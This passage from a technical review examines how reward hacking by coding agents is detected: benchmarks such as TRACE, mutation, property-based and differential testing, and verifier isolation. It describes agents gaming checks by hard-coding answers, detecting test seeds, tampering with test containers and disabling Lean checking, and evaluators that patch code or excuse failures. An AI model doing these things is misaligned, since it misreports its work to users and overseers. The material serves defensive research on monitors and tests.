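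*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested newer models on TRACE, a set of 517 conversations between a user and a coding agent. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the conversations, and three software engineers checked them. About half contain a reward hack, and the hacks span 54 categories. GPT-5.2 scored 45% when it judged one conversation at a time and 63% when it could compare several.

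The paper describes the 63% as the share of hacks detected, but by its own definition it is a macro F1 score. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of hacks caught. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for hacks and the F1 for honest conversations. On the full set, a coin toss would score about 50%. A monitor that never raised a false alarm could score 63% while catching only 35% of the hacks.

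The models were fairly good at recognising changed tests and much worse at recognising hacks that depend on context. In one conversation, for example, the agent raised a time limit instead of making the code faster. The models also tended to excuse a hack if the user in the conversation had accepted the result.

### Why the detection rates differ

| Study | What the grader read | How the researchers knew the truth | Result |
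|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor and colleagues | One short program | Human review, mainly of flagged programs | One false alarm and no known misses on problems with sound tests |
| *ImpossibleBench* | Transcripts of short tasks and of work on large projects | No honest solution could pass | 86–89% caught on short tasks, 42–65% on large projects |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Long invented conversations | Labels checked by engineers | Macro F1 of 45% singly and 63% in groups |

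A table of stored answers is easy to spot in a thirty-line program. Shortcuts are harder to spot in a large project, where one may be a single line among many, and the grader needs information about how the project should behave to identify that line as wrong.

How a study identifies cheating also affects how well detection methods appear to work. Gabor and colleagues found most of their cases through the methods they were testing, which makes those methods look better. *ImpossibleBench* counts every pass as cheating, including any that came from a misunderstanding, which makes its monitors look worse. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants known shortcuts in a task so that software can record with certainty whether an agent used one, though an agent may also find a shortcut that nobody planted.

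Even a good grader raises many false alarms when cheating is rare. According to Gabor and colleagues, METR found reward hacking in 2.3% of GPT-5's runs, using a detection method that missed 16.7% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs. At those rates, 1,000 runs would include 23 hacks. The method would flag 19 of them along with 45 honest runs, so only about 30% of its flags would be right. A person would examine 64 runs instead of 1,000 but would miss about four hacks.

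### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects mistakes. A tool makes small changes to a correct program and runs the suite on each changed version, called a mutant. A mutant that still passes usually points to a missing test. The table shows three mutants of the correct `is_prime` function, each run against the visible tests for 2, 3, 4 and 7.

| Planted fault | Effect | Do the visible tests notice? |
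|---|---|---|
| Stop the loop one number too early | Accepts 4 as prime | Yes |
| Replace `n < 2` with `n < 1` | Accepts 1 as prime | No |
| Try only even divisors | Accepts 9, 15 and 25 as prime | No |

Adding tests for 1 and 9 would catch the two surviving mutants. For numbers above 1, the third mutant behaves the same as the rule "2 and every odd number", so mutation testing could have exposed that gap in the tests before any model wrote the rule.

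Some mutants are harmless. Replacing `n < 2` with `n <= 1` makes no difference for whole numbers, so no test can catch it and someone has to dismiss it. The method also needs a correct program to start from. If the starting program is wrong, a test that checks for its wrong output will also catch many mutants.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) applied the same idea to the graders of 40 scientific computing tasks by damaging the correct outputs instead of the program. The damage included scaling numbers, adding noise, shuffling rows and deleting values. Thirty-five of the graders accepted no clearly wrong output. One of the other five checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table, so it accepted a file in which every location of the optimum was "not a number".

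Rajan repaired four of the five graders so that they rejected every listed damaged output and still accepted the correct one. The fifth accepted a map whose values were 34% too high, and only an expert in the field could decide how much error to allow. Models had tried to fool all five graders and failed, so testing the graders on deliberately damaged outputs revealed weaknesses that those attacks had missed.

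### Rules instead of expected answers

An ordinary test of `is_prime` needs someone to work out the right answer for its input. Property-based testing uses rules that must hold for every input, and a tool generates inputs in search of one that breaks a rule. Two rules are enough for numbers above 1:

- If `a` and `b` are whole numbers above 1, `is_prime(a * b)` must return False.
- Every whole number above 1 must have a divisor above 1 for which `is_prime` returns True.

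The odd-number rule breaks the first of these whenever `a` and `b` are both odd. If the tool draws them at random from 2 to 100, that happens about a quarter of the time, so a test of twenty pairs would miss the fault less than 1% of the time. The lookup table for 2, 3 and 7 never breaks the first rule, because it rejects all products, but it breaks the second at 5, whose only divisor above 1 is 5 itself. Every wrong function breaks at least one of the two rules somewhere above 1, although a finite run of generated inputs could still miss the mistake.

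Such rules suit tests written by models, because GPT-4o was better at choosing valid inputs than at working out the correct outputs. But a model can also write a rule that is too weak. Gabor and colleagues recount that GenProg, the early repair tool, once had to fix a program that sorted lists. The repaired program always returned an empty list, which passed because the check only tested whether the output was in order. A second rule requiring the output to contain the same items as the input would have caught this.

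Combinations of features need a similar plan. If each test uses five features at once, six well-chosen tests can cover all 45 pairs of ten features. When such a test fails, someone still has to find out which features conflict. In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues found that showing the agent such tests had mixed results.

### Comparing with a program that already works

Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs. Someone with a slow but trustworthy `is_prime` can use it to check a faster one on a million numbers without working out any answers by hand.

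Rajan used this method on patches that coding agents had written to fix deliberately inserted bugs. All the patches had passed their tests, and a correct fix was available for each task. Claude Opus 5.5 read the issue, the correct fix and the agent's patch, then wrote a script that called the changed code on a few inputs. The script ran twice on the correct version, to exclude results that varied by chance, and once on the agent's version.

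Of the 873 patches with a clear result, 530 (61%) behaved differently from the correct fix on at least one input, and 169 (19%) did so on an input that the issue described. A model reviewer judged only 60 of these (6.9% of the 873) to be wrong fixes. Most of the others differed in harmless ways, such as in the order or format of the output. One of the wrong fixes detected the random seeds that the tests used and returned stored answers. Another removed security checks from a login service.

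A second model reviewer was stricter. The share of wrong fixes is 6.4% if both reviewers have to agree and 10.5% if one is enough. No person labelled these cases, so both figures depend on the models' judgement.

The number of passes judged false can depend heavily on which differences from the reference solution count as errors. Rajan also checked 1,344 passing patches by leading models on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark. Of these, 542 behaved differently from the reference solution on a stated requirement, but after several model reviews only 12 (0.9% of the patches checked) counted as wrong. Another auditing system, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of the passing DeepSWE runs it examined. The two audits used different runs, models and rules, so we can't tell from either figure how many DeepSWE passes are false.

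Most new features have no reference program to compare with, but the previous version of the software can serve as one for any behaviour that isn't supposed to change. Comparing the two versions would catch the damage to older behaviour that Ahmed and colleagues found.

### New tests that reject the correct solution

Developers can also ask a model to write the missing tests, but many of these will be wrong. Rajan measured this on SWE-bench Verified tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 first tried to write patches that passed the existing tests without solving the issue. On 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%), at least one passing patch behaved differently from the developers' fix. The same model then wrote new tests meant to reject such patches.

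Before keeping a new test, Rajan ran it on the developers' fix and discarded it if the fix failed. This step is called a gate. Of 111 new tests, 105 gave a clear result, and 65 of those (61.9%) failed. Rajan looked more closely at six faulty tests from a run without the gate and found a specific mistake in each. One expected Django's `escape` function to decode special characters in HTML, but the function is meant to encode them.

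The gate removes wrong tests but keeps useless ones. `assert is_prime(7)` passes on the correct function, but also on the odd-number rule and the lookup table. A test intended to catch a particular wrong program must therefore pass on the correct program and fail on the wrong one.

Rajan asked a model to judge the second condition by reading, then checked its verdicts by running the tests. In the runs with the gate, 16 of the 42 claims that could be checked were wrong, because the test passed on both programs. In the run without the gate, the model claimed that the new tests had repaired 7 of 8 weak tasks, but execution confirmed only one. Running the test on both programs takes little compute and gives a definite answer, so there is little reason to rely on a model's opinion for this condition.

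Automatic strengthening can work when these decisions are based on execution results. In a later, larger audit, Rajan produced tests that met both conditions for 290 of 324 wrong fixes.

The gate also misses some bad tests, because it treats the reference solution as the definition of correct. The test from OpenAI's audit that required the name `get_annotation` would pass the gate, since the developers' own solution uses that name. In ordinary work, developers usually have no finished solution to run the tests on. They can use the old version of the program to check tests of existing behaviour, but someone has to compare the expected values for new behaviour with the specification.

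Manual repair is slow and incomplete. According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, or about 50 minutes per task. In a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still found a way to pass 23 with wrong programs. One of these programs was supposed to rewrite database queries but was just a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

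### Who writes, changes and runs the tests

Better tests don't help if the agent controls the verdict. *Veritas* (2026) explains how an exploit that solved no tasks scored 100% on three benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. The official verifier ran its tests in a container (an isolated software environment) that the agent or its patch could modify, and it accepted whatever results the tests reported. Making the test files read-only would not have been enough, because the agent could still have changed the software that runs them.

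*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build on their own earlier code, runs each final check in a separate container on a copy of the agent's work. Most of these checks also repeat tests of earlier behaviour, and the agent gets no credit for a step unless all the tests pass. The copy still contains the agent's code, which could interfere with tests that run beside it. A safer check would use its own clean test files and test software, run the agent's program as a separate process, and compare the outputs outside that process.

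The agent can still add its own tests while it works and propose changes to tests that are out of date. Someone else compares each proposed change with the specification before it affects the final check. The final tests should come from a person, or from a model that has read the specification but not the code.

A model that does the final check also needs some independence from the model whose work it checks. *VeriHarness* (2026) cites research showing that a grader's errors tend to match those of models from the same family. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes a robotics system that never counts a model's own claim of completion as success, and warns that a verifier that the model can influence would confirm the model's errors.

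Even a separate evaluator can fail to stick to its role. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes an evaluator that was supposed to score whole programs against a specification. Sometimes it fixed bugs in the code before scoring it, ran the code author's own tests instead of writing new ones, or argued that a failure was acceptable.

New instructions against this behaviour had a small and mixed effect. The correlation between the evaluator's scores and the results of the projects' own tests rose from 0.525 to 0.556, but its success rate at picking the best of up to four programs fell from 63.9% to 62.4%. Technical limits would be more dependable. For example, an evaluator without write access to the author's files can't repair them before scoring them.

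### Porting Bun to Rust

Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Sumner (2026) describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes his figure of 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and his estimate that a small team would have needed a full year.

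Bun's existing test suite served as a check on the new version, which is a better starting point than most agents have. The suite was older than the port, so its expected values could not reflect the port's mistakes. A test that runs a JavaScript program and examines its output also works on either version. Running the old Bun could also show how it behaved in cases that no test covered.

But passing the old test suite could not show that the port had fixed the crashes in Bun. Sumner started the project partly because he was worried about those crashes, and the existing tests had presumably missed the faults behind them. The Rust compiler provides a different kind of check by rejecting many memory errors before the program runs, though it doesn't give this protection to sections that the programmer marks as unsafe.

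Sumner took other steps beyond running the tests. He spent about three hours discussing the work with Claude before any code existed. Willison (2026), a software developer who summarised the account, also mentions trial runs and adversarial review, in which a reviewer looks for faults. Claude Code has run on the port since version 2.1.181, released on 17 June 2026, three weeks before Sumner published his account. He reports that startup was 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change.

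Willison found the version number Bun 1.4.0 in his own copy of Claude Code, while the latest public release was 1.3.14. This supports Sumner's claim that the new version was in use, but gives little evidence of how well that version works. Claude Code probably uses only some of Bun's features, so a fault in the others could have gone unnoticed. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model. A stronger independent check would run the old and new versions on many public projects and compare the results.

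### Whether checks wear out as models improve

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team argues that any verifier only approximates what the user wants, and that users often can't fully say what they want until a bad result shows them what they left out. A model trained to satisfy the verifier learns to exploit the difference between what it checks and what the user wants. The team concludes that no fixed check can stay effective as models improve, so developers have to keep rebuilding their verifiers.

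Its main experiment trained a model on coding tasks while a monitor read the record of each attempt and penalised suspicious steps, such as looking up the original fix. After each stage of training, a model reviewer looked for new tricks and added them to the monitor's list. The table gives average results on three versions of SWE-bench.

| Attempts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
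|---|---|---|
| Passed and not flagged | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed but flagged | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

An ordinary pass rate would have favoured the model trained without the monitor. But the same monitor supplied the penalties during training and the flags in this table, so part of the improvement may come from the model learning to avoid the listed patterns. Human review of the unflagged passes would help settle this. The comparison also has no version with a fixed list, so it can't show that updating the list mattered.

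Rajan tests this more directly, using two attackers of different strength on the same 49 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 found passing patches that behaved differently from the correct fix on 22.4% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them on an average of 57.8%. On inputs that the issue described, the rates were 8.2% and 21.8%. Both models faced the same tests, so a suite that holds up against one model may not hold up against a stronger one. This supports the Qwen Team's claim as it applies to tests that only sample a program's behaviour.

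However, the attackers had instructions to cheat and saw the first 30 lines of the correct fix. Without those lines, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%. These figures measure how much cheating the tests allow, and a model at ordinary work may not cheat even when it could, as GPT-6 Astra's record on Terminal-Bench suggests.

The claim is too strong for exact checks. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) had agents improve programs that solve Boolean satisfiability problems, and credits a two-stage verifier designed with human expertise for keeping the work reliable. When such a program reports a solution, a checker can put the values into the formula and test whether it is true. A more capable agent can't make a false solution pass this check, so the check itself doesn't need to change.

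The Qwen Team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether it behaves correctly. But the theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is correct, and it doesn't show whether a verifier gets worse as models improve.

The software that runs an exact check can still need repair. In one Terminal-Bench task, Rajan found that the verifier accepted a Lean proof after the submission had switched off part of Lean's checking. Running the existing proof checker more strictly would fix this without the need for a new one.

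The model's training doesn't change within a single correction loop, so the main time to review a verifier is when a new model takes over. A developer can then ask the new model to write wrong programs that pass the current tests, run them to confirm they are wrong, and add a test to catch each one. Rajan describes another project that used repeated attacks and repairs of this kind on Terminal-Bench, reducing the success rate of attacks by Claude Opus 5 from 69.9% to 12.1%.
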